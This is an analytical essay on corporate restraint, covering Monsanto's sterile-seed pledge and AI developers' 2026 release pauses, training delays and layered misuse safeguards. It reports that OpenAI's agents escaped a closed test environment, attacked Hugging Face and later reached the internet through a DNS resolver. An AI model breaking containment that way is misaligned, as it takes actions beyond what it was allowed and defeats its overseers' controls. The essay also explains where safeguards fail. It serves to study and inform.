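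Congress has still not passed it. On 25 September 2026, lawmakers introduced a new version that would bar federal agencies from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) explained that agencies could use such systems only with explicit permission from Congress. The bill would also withhold some federal grants from states that did not pass matching bans, and those bans would cover many of the local police departments that Amazon and Microsoft had refused to supply.

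OpenAI tried to prompt action on voice cloning by showing Voice Engine to senior policymakers from the summer of 2023, before the public knew about it. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls covered AI-generated voices, but only after the fake Biden calls, which were made with a product already on sale. OpenAI also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. Sixteen months later, in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted it, and that this terrified him.

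## What restraint costs the firm: sterile seeds and AI products

Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI lost little income when they restricted face recognition and voice cloning, because each had much larger businesses. A promise that costs a company little is easy to keep, so it may last longer than an expensive one. But it is also weaker evidence of the company's motives, since a firm that did not care about the harm might make the same promise. Monsanto's promise about sterile seeds can be used to test both ideas, because it cost the company almost nothing in 1999 and became more expensive eight years later, when Monsanto bought the technology.

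### The patent and the promise

On 3 March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton-seed company in Mississippi, received a patent on a way to stop harvested seeds from germinating. USDA explains that the method adds three genes to a plant, two from bacteria and one from another plant. Before selling the seed, the company treats it with a chemical that turns on one of the bacterial genes, which prepares the plant gene to work later. The farmer's crop then grows normally until its own seeds are nearly mature, when the plant gene becomes active and stops them from making the protein they need to germinate. The farmer can sell the harvest but can't grow another crop from it. Untreated seed produces fertile offspring, so the company can still multiply its stock.

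Monsanto announced plans in spring 1998 to merge with Delta and Pine Land. Opponents argued that seed sterility technology would force poor farmers who replant part of their harvest to buy seed every year. In June 1999 Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, took these concerns to Monsanto's board, and on 4 October Shapiro publicly promised that the company would not commercialise the technology.

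The promise still allowed related research. Monsanto had studied a method that would switch off only the valuable engineered trait in saved seed, which would still grow. Shapiro wrote that the company was not spending money on such methods, but he did not rule them out. Canada's National Farmers Union noticed this, and its president told The Western Producer that the promise was welcome "in a very small sort of way".

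In 2000, governments took a broader position that applied to trait-switching methods as well as sterile seeds. The members of the UN's biodiversity convention recommended that no country approve field tests of these technologies until scientific data justified them, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)*. They also advised against commercial use until strict assessments had covered the effects on ecology, farmers' livelihoods and food security. This became known as a moratorium, but it was only a recommendation, and the United States has never joined the convention.

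### Why the promise was cheap

Sterile seeds were still years from sale in 1999. USDA's most optimistic date for commercial cotton was 2004.

The eventual product might not have earned much either. Seed companies already had some protection in hybrid crops such as maize and sunflower, because saved hybrid seed grows into uneven, lower-yielding plants. Sterility would have added the most protection in crops such as cotton, soybeans and wheat, but USDA doubted that it would be worth the time and expense for many varieties. It also noted that few American farmers saved seed. Saving seed was much more common in poorer countries, where opposition to the technology was also strong.

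Monsanto could also collect most of its seed income without sterile seeds. Companies already asked farmers to agree not to replant engineered seed, and IATP's *How the Terminator Terminates* describes sterility as a way to build that protection into the plant. Patents gave such terms legal force. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that a farmer could not grow new crops of Monsanto's patented soybeans from harvested beans without permission. Sterile seeds would have saved the company some policing and lawsuits.

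Keeping the plan, however, was expensive. Graham (2001), in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, writes that the controversy was hurting Monsanto's image and share price and risked scaring off potential foreign buyers of the company. A promise should be judged by its net cost, which is the profit given up minus the harm to the firm avoided. For Monsanto in 1999, it was probably negative.

### How the wording narrowed

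Monsanto's 2005 report on its public commitments described the 1999 promise as a commitment not to commercialise sterile seeds "in food crops". Shapiro's letter had not limited the promise to food crops. Campaigners noticed the difference in February 2006, and the emails that ETC Group (2006) published show how the company responded.

A spokesman for Monsanto UK first denied that anything had changed and quoted a line from the 1999 letter about not ruling out future development. But that line refers to methods that leave seeds fertile, so it did not support his argument. Two days later he wrote that the promise covered all crops. On 27 February the company's director of public policy apologised for the "confusion" and said Monsanto stood by its commitment not to use methods that make seeds sterile, "Period." She explained that the report was meant to distinguish sterile seeds from trait switching.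 ETC Group, which opposes the technology, did not believe the change was an accident.

Greenpeace (2006) reported on 2 March that Monsanto had restored the original wording. In August Monsanto agreed to buy Delta and Pine Land for $1.5 billion, after an earlier attempt collapsed in 1999. ETC Group's *Monsanto Announces Takeover of Delta & Pine Land and Terminator Seed Technology* (2006) reports that a spokeswoman, asked about sterile seeds, said the company did not intend to use them but again cited the pledge as covering food crops. The limit to food crops mattered because Delta and Pine Land's main product was cotton seed. A later version of the pledge, quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *What's the controversy over 'terminator' seeds?*, also mentions only food crops.

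Nobody has ever sold sterile seeds of this kind, and the original patents have expired. Monsanto therefore kept even its broad 1999 promise, although the company stopped repeating it in full.

### Do cheap promises last longer?

A company that cares only about profit will keep a promise as long as

G < P

where G is what it would gain by breaking the promise and P is what breaking it would cost in lost customers, protests and legal trouble. A cheap promise starts with a small G. But both quantities change, so the cost on the day of the announcement says little about the cost five years later.

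For Monsanto, G was close to zero in 1999 and rose when it bought the patent's co-owner. Together the two companies supplied 57% of American cotton seed in 2005, though Monsanto planned to sell its existing cotton-seed business, which accounted for about 14%. The narrower wording appeared shortly before the purchase, as one would expect if promises weaken when keeping them costs more. But P was also high. More than 500 organisations were calling for a ban, and governments had reaffirmed the international moratorium in March 2006. The case can't show whether Monsanto would have held back without that pressure.

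Delta and Pine Land is a rough comparison, because it faced the same protests over the same technology but had more to gain from it. It did not promise to stop. GMWatch's *Farmers concerned over terminator patent* (2005) reproduces the company's statement about its work on sterile seeds: "We never really backed off." AstraZeneca, a much more diversified British company, had renounced the technology in June 1999, before Monsanto did.

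Amazon's pause on police use of face recognition cost it little and was still in force almost six years later, though it had gaps. Withholding voice cloning also cost OpenAI little, yet within two years of previewing Voice Engine the company was offering custom voices to more customers. The consent check it had developed probably lowered P, since a company can more easily defend selling a product that has a safeguard. Low cost helps a promise last, but the company may still change its mind when the product becomes more useful or less controversial.

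### What cost reveals about motives

A promise is evidence of good motives only if firms that care about the harm are more likely to make it than firms that don't. Cost matters because it can deter indifferent firms more than caring ones. In an example with invented percentages, an observer starts out thinking the two kinds of firm are equally likely. If 90% of caring firms and 80% of indifferent ones would make a cheap promise, hearing it raises the probability that the firm cares from 50% to just 53%. If 60% of caring firms but only 10% of indifferent ones would make an expensive promise, hearing it raises the probability to 86%.

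Monsanto's critics reasoned similarly. In *Terminator Terminated?* (1999), RAFI, the campaign group that later became ETC Group, quoted its research director, Hope Shand, who said the company would never have given up potential profits "just because it was an immoral technology". RAFI credited public opposition instead. Graham also stresses pressure, above all from the Rockefeller Foundation. Neither account proves that Shapiro was insincere. Monsanto gave up so little by making the promise that an executive would probably have made it whether or not he was sincere.

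Even a large sacrifice can be misleading evidence of restraint if the company had little choice. Hospira stopped selling thiopental altogether, but it was under pressure from Italy, and leaving the market cost it little because the drug was a tiny part of its business.

### AI products on the same scale

AI developers withhold things of very different value to them.

| What the developer withholds | What it gives up | What it can still sell | Evidence of motive |
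|---|---|---|---|
| A side product, such as voice cloning | Fees from a small market | Its main models and preset voices | Weak |
| The weights of a model it sells access to | Wider adoption by outside developers | Access to the same model | Very weak |
| A new flagship model, for some months | The extra income it would bring over the old one | The previous flagship | Moderate, and stronger once rivals catch up |
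| All further flagship models | Most of its future business | Older models that lose value each year | Strong |

Keeping weights private is the closest match to Monsanto's position, because it can protect both the public and the developer's income. If OpenAI or Anthropic published the weights of a leading model, hosting companies could sell access to it without paying for its training. Even a developer with no concern for safety would therefore keep them private. That incentive should also make the policy last, and both companies have kept to it so far. A firm that uses open weights to attract users, as Meta did with Llama 2, gives up more by closing its models, so closing them would be stronger evidence about its motives.

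The cost of withholding a flagship model depends heavily on competitors. A developer might earn $100 million a week from its current model and be able to earn $110 million with the new one. Withholding the new model costs $10 million a week while customers have nothing better to switch to. If a rival then releases an equally good model and a fifth of the customers leave, weekly income falls to $80 million and the cost of withholding rises to $30 million. A developer that holds back while it is ahead has therefore shown less willingness to give up income than one that keeps holding back after a rival has caught up.

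Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, those choices are better evidence of its motives than its decision to keep its weights closed. To judge what they cost the firm, outsiders would need to know how much revenue was at stake and how close competitors were.

### The charge that withholding is publicity

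Critics of AI developers argue that withholding a model can advertise it, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors how powerful it is. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes this charge against Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April 2026. It compares the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI promoted the model's writing ability while warning about disinformation and spam. People later greeted its successor, GPT-3, with enthusiasm. The article says Anthropic's caution may be justified but also has "elements of a publicity stunt".

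According to the article, Anthropic had little to lose by building interest in Mythos Preview while it prepared a commercial version, as long as the model outperformed its competitors. That fits the flagship example above. But the argument depends on a coming commercial release, which, according to the same article, Anthropic had not announced. If the model never went on sale, it would bring in much less revenue, even if it became famous.

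One reply is that the danger was real. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and could crash any machine running it that accepted ordinary network connections. The flaw has since been fixed, so there is evidence for this part of the warning beyond Anthropic's word. The company's larger claim, of thousands of serious vulnerabilities, was harder to check at the time because 99% were still unfixed and it had not said how many it had validated. The reply is weaker for GPT-2, since OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions by the time it released the full one.

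A defender can also point out that Anthropic could have had both publicity and sales from a normal launch, by publishing the same impressive test results and selling the model to everyone. Instead it offered selected organisations $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. This supports the defence, though less than the $100 million figure suggests, because credits cost a developer less than their face value and introduced Mythos Preview to companies such as JPMorganChase that might later pay for it.

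Publicity can also be part of a sincere plan. OpenAI said it wanted its handling of GPT-2 to set a precedent, which required publicity. Amodei hopes that careful practices will attract employees and customers, pushing other developers to copy them. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. On this view, restraint spreads through publicity, but publicity also lowers the net cost of holding back, which makes the decision weaker evidence of sincerity.

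Critics who call these announcements publicity are therefore right that the companies benefited, but that does not show that the companies invented the risks. Whether a restriction works also does not depend on the company's motives, since a flaw that a software maker fixes before attackers find it is fixed whatever Anthropic's reasons were.

### Anthropic's share price on 30 November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so their price now gives a daily measure of what investors expect from the company. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose roughly 7% at the market's opening, and *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (AP, 2026) reports that they closed 15.9% higher. The shares might have fallen if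 investors had expected the delay to be very expensive. Their rise could suggest that restraint cost Anthropic nothing, or was even profitable.

But other news reached the market at the same time. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat common forms of encryption, and on Monday Reuters reported that the company planned an announcement about encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, Tangermann (2026) considered this a major reason for the rise. Other technology shares were also recovering from a sell-off. Alphabet gained 7.35% and the security company Palo Alto Networks 10.14%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

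Economists usually handle this problem with an event study, which subtracts the return a share would normally have earned that day from its actual return. A crude version subtracts the Nasdaq's rise of about 1.4% and leaves 14.5 percentage points unexplained. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reported a large gain on the previous trading day, before the training delay was public. The Nasdaq rose 2.31% that day, so the same subtraction leaves 8.7 points unexplained. A proper event study estimates a share's normal return from months of earlier prices, but Anthropic had traded for only six days. The shares had also fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, according to Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026), so part of the rise may have been a rebound.

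Even a clean measurement would capture only what investors expected, and they could be wrong. They might have thought the delay would lose some sales but reduce the risk of a disastrous theft of the model's weights, in which case the price could rise even though the delay had a real cost. Delaying training doesn't take any existing product off the market, so any lost sales would come months later, when the next model would otherwise have been ready. The cost will depend on what competitors have released by then and how many of Anthropic's customers have switched to them.

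## Buying time: frontier models held back in 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic put off training a model for six weeks, but it still intends to train it. The delay can only affect timing, whereas the drug makers wanted prisons never to have their products and Shapiro promised that Monsanto would not sell sterile seeds at all.

A company that withholds a product to gain time assumes that others will catch up. It succeeds if somebody finishes useful work before then, such as repairing vulnerable software, passing a law or building better safeguards. If the company instead wants to deny the product to some users for good, it has failed once they get it elsewhere, even if that takes ten years.

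AI developers held back models in 2026 mostly to gain time. They call this "pacing", which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability arrive. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and that OpenAI had paused some work, but that "neither is stopping".

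### How much time a company gains

The basic relation is

T = min(H, L)

where T is the time gained, H is how long the company holds the product back, and L is how long its rivals take to offer an equivalent. Both H and L start on the day the company could have released the product.

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, but a Brown University team published an equivalent model after six, so OpenAI gained six months. Amazon's pause on police use of its face recognition has lasted for years, but rivals were already selling the technology to police when it began, so Amazon gained no time.

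If a company plans to release its model before rivals catch up, it can gain more time by waiting longer. If rivals will catch up first, waiting longer gains no more time, and the company has to slow them down instead, perhaps by keeping its methods secret or persuading them to hold back too.

The relation also applies to a model that does not exist yet. If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and finishes its next model six weeks late, the new capability reaches the world six weeks later than it would have. If the developer is only two weeks ahead, the rival reaches the capability first, and the delay postpones its arrival by only two weeks.

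### Theft, internal use and rivals' reactions

The formula assumes that everyone gets the model on the same date, but someone who steals the weights gets it earlier. If the theft happens two months into a nine-month hold, the thief has the model seven months before the public does. The people a developer most wants to keep out may therefore get it first.

A developer can also withhold a model from customers while its own staff use it. Axios reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. If a withheld model speeds up work on its successor, the next dangerous capability could arrive sooner.

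Rivals may also react, so L can change after the company announces its decision. They learn from the announcement that the capability is possible, and some may assign more people to developing it. But a rival that takes the warning seriously may hold back its own version.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Roughly 50 partners initially got access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair important software before attackers had a model as strong. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

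In the same announcement, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027 if counted from 2 June. It warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

Three events could mark the end of Anthropic's lead.

| Event in 2026 | Time since 7 April | Did it end the lead? |
|---|---|---|
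| 7 August: OpenAI decides that its unreleased model Astra may have critical cyber capabilities | 4 months | Not for the public, because OpenAI held Astra back at first |
| August: Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 4 to 5 months | Partly, since the model was strong at this work but behind the best closed models |
| 4 November: Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 7 months | Probably, since British government tests found it comparable to Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5 |

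For attackers, L was therefore between four and seven months. Anthropic's hold is harder to date because the company later released models of this class with safeguards, and whether this ended the hold depends on how well the safeguards work. Safeguards do little to protect open weights, so the dates for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro matter more here.

Anthropic's forecast looks roughly right, or slightly too slow. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared five months after the forecast, a month before the predicted window opened. But the forecast was about many companies, so one model isn't enough to confirm it.

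Part of L came from OpenAI's own restraint. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing the release of one of its own models because of its hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to the administration. If OpenAI had released Astra without safeguards in August, Anthropic's restriction would have gained only about four months.

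### What defenders did with the time

By 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, or about 180 a day. Finding a flaw protects users only after the software's maker has fixed it and they have installed the fix, and Anthropic said that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Its June update gave the number found but not the number fixed.

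A moratorium achieves more when partners repair flaws faster, as a rough example shows. Ten thousand flaws across 50 partners is 200 each. If one partner can check and repair five a week, it will have repaired 150 after 30 weeks, which is about how long Kimi K3.1 Pro took to appear. Anyone who finds the other 50 with the new model can then exploit them. Repairing seven a week instead of five would let the partner finish in time, as would extending the moratorium by ten weeks.

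Anthropic drew a similar conclusion and said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release. Anthropic also began selling Claude Security, a product that uses publicly available models to scan code and suggest patches, and offered trusted security teams the tools it had built for its partners.

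Only about 200 organisations had or were about to get Mythos Preview, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. But those 200 protect many others. The new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Admitting more organisations would speed up repairs, but an attacker might get access to the model through any one of them.

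The delay also gave Anthropic time to work on safeguards. In June it said that it did not have safeguards robust enough to put a model like this on general release, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. Such safeguards are difficult to design for cybersecurity because a defender testing a network and a criminal attacking it may ask for much the same help.

OpenAI later described its own policy in similar terms. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called the period before advanced hacking abilities become widely available "a defender's window".

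### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI interrupted its training twice in 2026, both times because its models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. The pauses mainly benefited OpenAI rather than defenders elsewhere, because it needed time to repair its own research systems.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results.

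When OpenAI published this account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, tests, other research and work on customer products continued. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

The new controls disconnected higher-risk work from the internet and extended automated monitoring to more of the company's training. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

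Despite the repairs, on 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Five days later OpenAI disclosed the incident and said it was again pausing the training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped" until the company had hardened its systems. Inference means running an existing model, so this stop went further than halting training.

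OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more tests in which its staff tried to break the system. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the public learned of this on 23 October, when the company said it had tightened security and barred internet access.

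A pause tied to a repair ends when the repair is done, which makes it easier for a firm to accept than an open-ended one. But the firm usually decides for itself when the repair is finished, and OpenAI's first judgement proved wrong within about five weeks of its August announcement. In September the company said it would probably have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

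### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

In August Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, Axios reported. In November the company announced a delay anyway, and Amodei said that no incident had caused it.

The announcement combined several measures, which apply at different stages of a model's life.

- **Training.** Anthropic will extend the delay to pre-training beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.
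- **General release.** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests and answers. It gave no end date.
- **Internal use.** The company limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- **Research on successors.** For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. It calls this an experiment.
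- **Staff.** More than 100 technical employees are moving from work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved in the preceding months.

The release pause and the training delay are easy to confuse. Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei describing the release pause separately, but the article's headline, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, could be read as applying the six weeks to a release.

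*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released three weeks before the announcement, stayed available along with Anthropic's other current models. The company also continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

The limits on internal use address the use of a withheld model to build its successor, which restricted access to Mythos Preview had left open. But two weeks is a short wait, and Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for legislation that would bind every developer.

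### How much delay the forecasters expect

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published the day after Amodei's essay, gives estimates for two milestones from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work.

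| Measure | Median postponement | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities | Other research continues |
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | About 2 weeks for the AI researcher, 4 weeks for the white-collar milestone | The wait applies throughout the period of rapid AI self-improvement |
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months for the AI researcher, 3.5–5 months for the white-collar milestone | The wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model |

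Lifland calls the assumption behind the longest wait generous and says the estimates for it are medians of wide distributions. He also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

The smallest figure, two or three days, is surprising because it is only about a twentieth of six weeks. It probably doesn't contradict Amodei's expectation that research will recover only part of the lost time, since he is probably talking about when the next model will be ready, while Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous. If researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, they can start the January run with better ones and carry those improvements into every later model. One model could then arrive several weeks late without delaying later milestones by much.

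A two-week wait has a larger modelled effect because it applies again to each new model. More models come before the white-collar milestone than before the AI researcher milestone, which probably explains why the later milestone moves further. The estimate is fragile because it depends on this repetition. Anthropic has promised an experiment, but has not committed to keeping the wait throughout a period when dropping it would be most tempting.

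The mathematician Olle Häggström reached a higher number with simpler arithmetic. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. That total is best read as an upper limit for six generations, because he deliberately assumed that no progress happens during the waits, whereas a real developer would keep working with its older models. His endpoint also differs from Lifland's, so the two totals are only roughly comparable.

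These models estimate when the technology arrives, which also depends on rivals. By the relation above, Anthropic's delay can postpone a capability by no more than Anthropic's lead. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are so close together. The description fits what Anthropic risks losing to competitors, but the same closeness means the world may gain less than six weeks.

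### Too little, or a reasonable first step?

Häggström considers even 84 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says that Anthropic proposes slowing to 85 when it ought to stop the car. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind the measures in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic wants to lead so that other developers copy its practices, but Mowshowitz considers its best practices "woefully inadequate" and therefore not worth a faster race, even if everyone copied them.

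Lifland's criticism is that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks that even if every American company slowed down, they would run out of time without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate one. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how soon researchers will learn to make very capable AI safe. Delays of weeks are a meaningful share of the time required if that takes a year or two, but a very small share if it takes ten.

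RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether with an illustrative calculation. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% when somebody else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. This conclusion depends on those two numbers and on the assumption that nobody else would slow down if Anthropic stopped. The calculation also compares only stopping with going quickly, so it is not an argument against a longer delay that would leave Anthropic in the lead.

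The measures are easier to defend as a first step. Lifland wants far more, but calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. A developer that tries a short wait can learn how to keep a new model out of routine research work, and how much the wait costs, before a law or agreement requires a longer one.

Counting days of postponement also leaves out the work people do in that time. If 100 employees spend the six weeks on security and alignment, they do 600 weeks of work, or about 12 years for one person. If that work prevents a theft of the weights, the benefit would be much larger than a two-day postponement suggests. But the same staff could have done this work without delaying training, so the delay helps only by letting them finish more of it before the next model exists.

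Some of StanislavKrym's readers doubted the delay was real. One, Archimedes, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training several models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be so damaging that an employee would probably expose it. The staff transfers are also harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Outsiders can't see Anthropic's original schedule, but the company has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", and they may be able to find out whether a run planned for November moved to January.

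## Refusals inside a general-purpose model compared with not selling

Anthropic said that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model like Claude Mythos Preview. A week later, it judged its own safeguards good enough. On 9 June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for any paying customer, and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations. The two models share the same weights, but Mythos 5 has some of Fable 5's strict safeguards switched off.

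Drug makers could not build refusals into their products. A vial of midazolam that sedates a surgical patient will also sedate a condemned prisoner, so Pfizer could only control who received it. When Pfizer declined a prison's order, it kept the drug. An AI developer that makes a model refuse certain requests still supplies the model, including its dangerous ability, to users whose requests are refused, so the protection lasts only as long as the safeguards work.

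### Five places to put a safeguard

A developer can start by leaving dangerous material, such as detailed work on making viruses spread more easily, out of the training data. The model then can't reveal what it never learned, however cleverly someone asks. Legitimate virologists can't get this help either, because the developer has no blocked capability to unlock for them. This layer holds up better than any other after the weights are released, though anyone who has the weights can train the model on the missing papers or paste them into a request.

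Leaving material out of the training data is also imprecise, because models can develop abilities that nobody set out to teach them. Anthropic did not explicitly train its Mythos-class models to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, but they did it better than specialised protein models. This skill is useful in gene therapy and could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the pair, mentions filtering of training data only in passing. Removing biology or hacking from the data would also have left the approved users of Mythos 5 without those abilities.

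The next layer is refusal training. Anthropic tested it largely on its own by sending Mythos 5 harmful requests in seven languages with no filters running. In 97.1% of cases, the answer did not help with the harm. The model refused only 0.03% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, so this layer rarely blocks legitimate users. But a failure rate of about 3% is too high for subjects such as biological weapons. Refusal training remains in a model when its weights are published, but it is often easy to undo. The knowledge also remains in the model, and Anthropic used a version without this training to measure its biology capabilities.

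Filters are AI systems separate from the main model. For hacking, a first check monitors the main model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Fable 5's filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work on building frontier AI. When a filter is triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Software that uses the API gets a refusal unless its developer has arranged for another model to take over.

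Filters mostly burden legitimate users, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of harmful requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, roughly 100 for every harmful request it stops. Filters also run on the developer's servers, so if the weights are released, they don't cover downloaded copies. Someone running a copy has no reason to add them.

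Developers use account checks to decide who may use a model with fewer filters. Approved security teams and biologists can do work that the filters would block, but applicants have to wait for approval, and small or unknown groups may not get it. Anthropic's checks on ordinary customers did not cover nationality. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

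The last layer is monitoring, which looks for misuse that no single request reveals, such as an attack spread over many innocent-looking questions. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it will not train on the data and will log every time a person looks at it. Customers with confidential files may still object. A developer can use what monitoring finds to close an account or improve a filter, but it cannot take back an answer already given. Like account checks, monitoring stops working once the weights are public.

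### One model for two groups of customers

The split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 resembles the way drug makers supply hospitals but not prisons. Mythos 5 went first to the partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists, who would get the model without the biology filters but with the hacking filters. Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next generations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, with separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

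Anthropic controls its approved customers more tightly than Pfizer controls its own. A hospital can pass its vials on to a prison, as one in Louisiana did. A Glasswing partner never receives the model's weights, and Anthropic can see how the partner uses the model and end its access. Anthropic can also permit one ability at a time, which is impossible with a drug.

The developer has less control over everyone else. Refused customers already have accounts on a system that can do what they want, so they can get it if the filter fails. Theft is also worse, because someone who steals Fable 5's weights also gets Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of accessing the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

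How much capability the public loses to the filters depends on the task. In an Anthropic test of turning known Firefox crashes into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts. Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when Fable 5's filters flag a request, succeeded in 8.8%. The gap was much smaller in a test of reproducing known flaws in open-source software from a short description, where Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. That is roughly true of writing difficult attacks but not of reproducing known flaws. A refused Fable 5 user may still get help from a weaker model, whereas a prison that Pfizer turns away gets no drug from the company.

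### How often the safeguards failed

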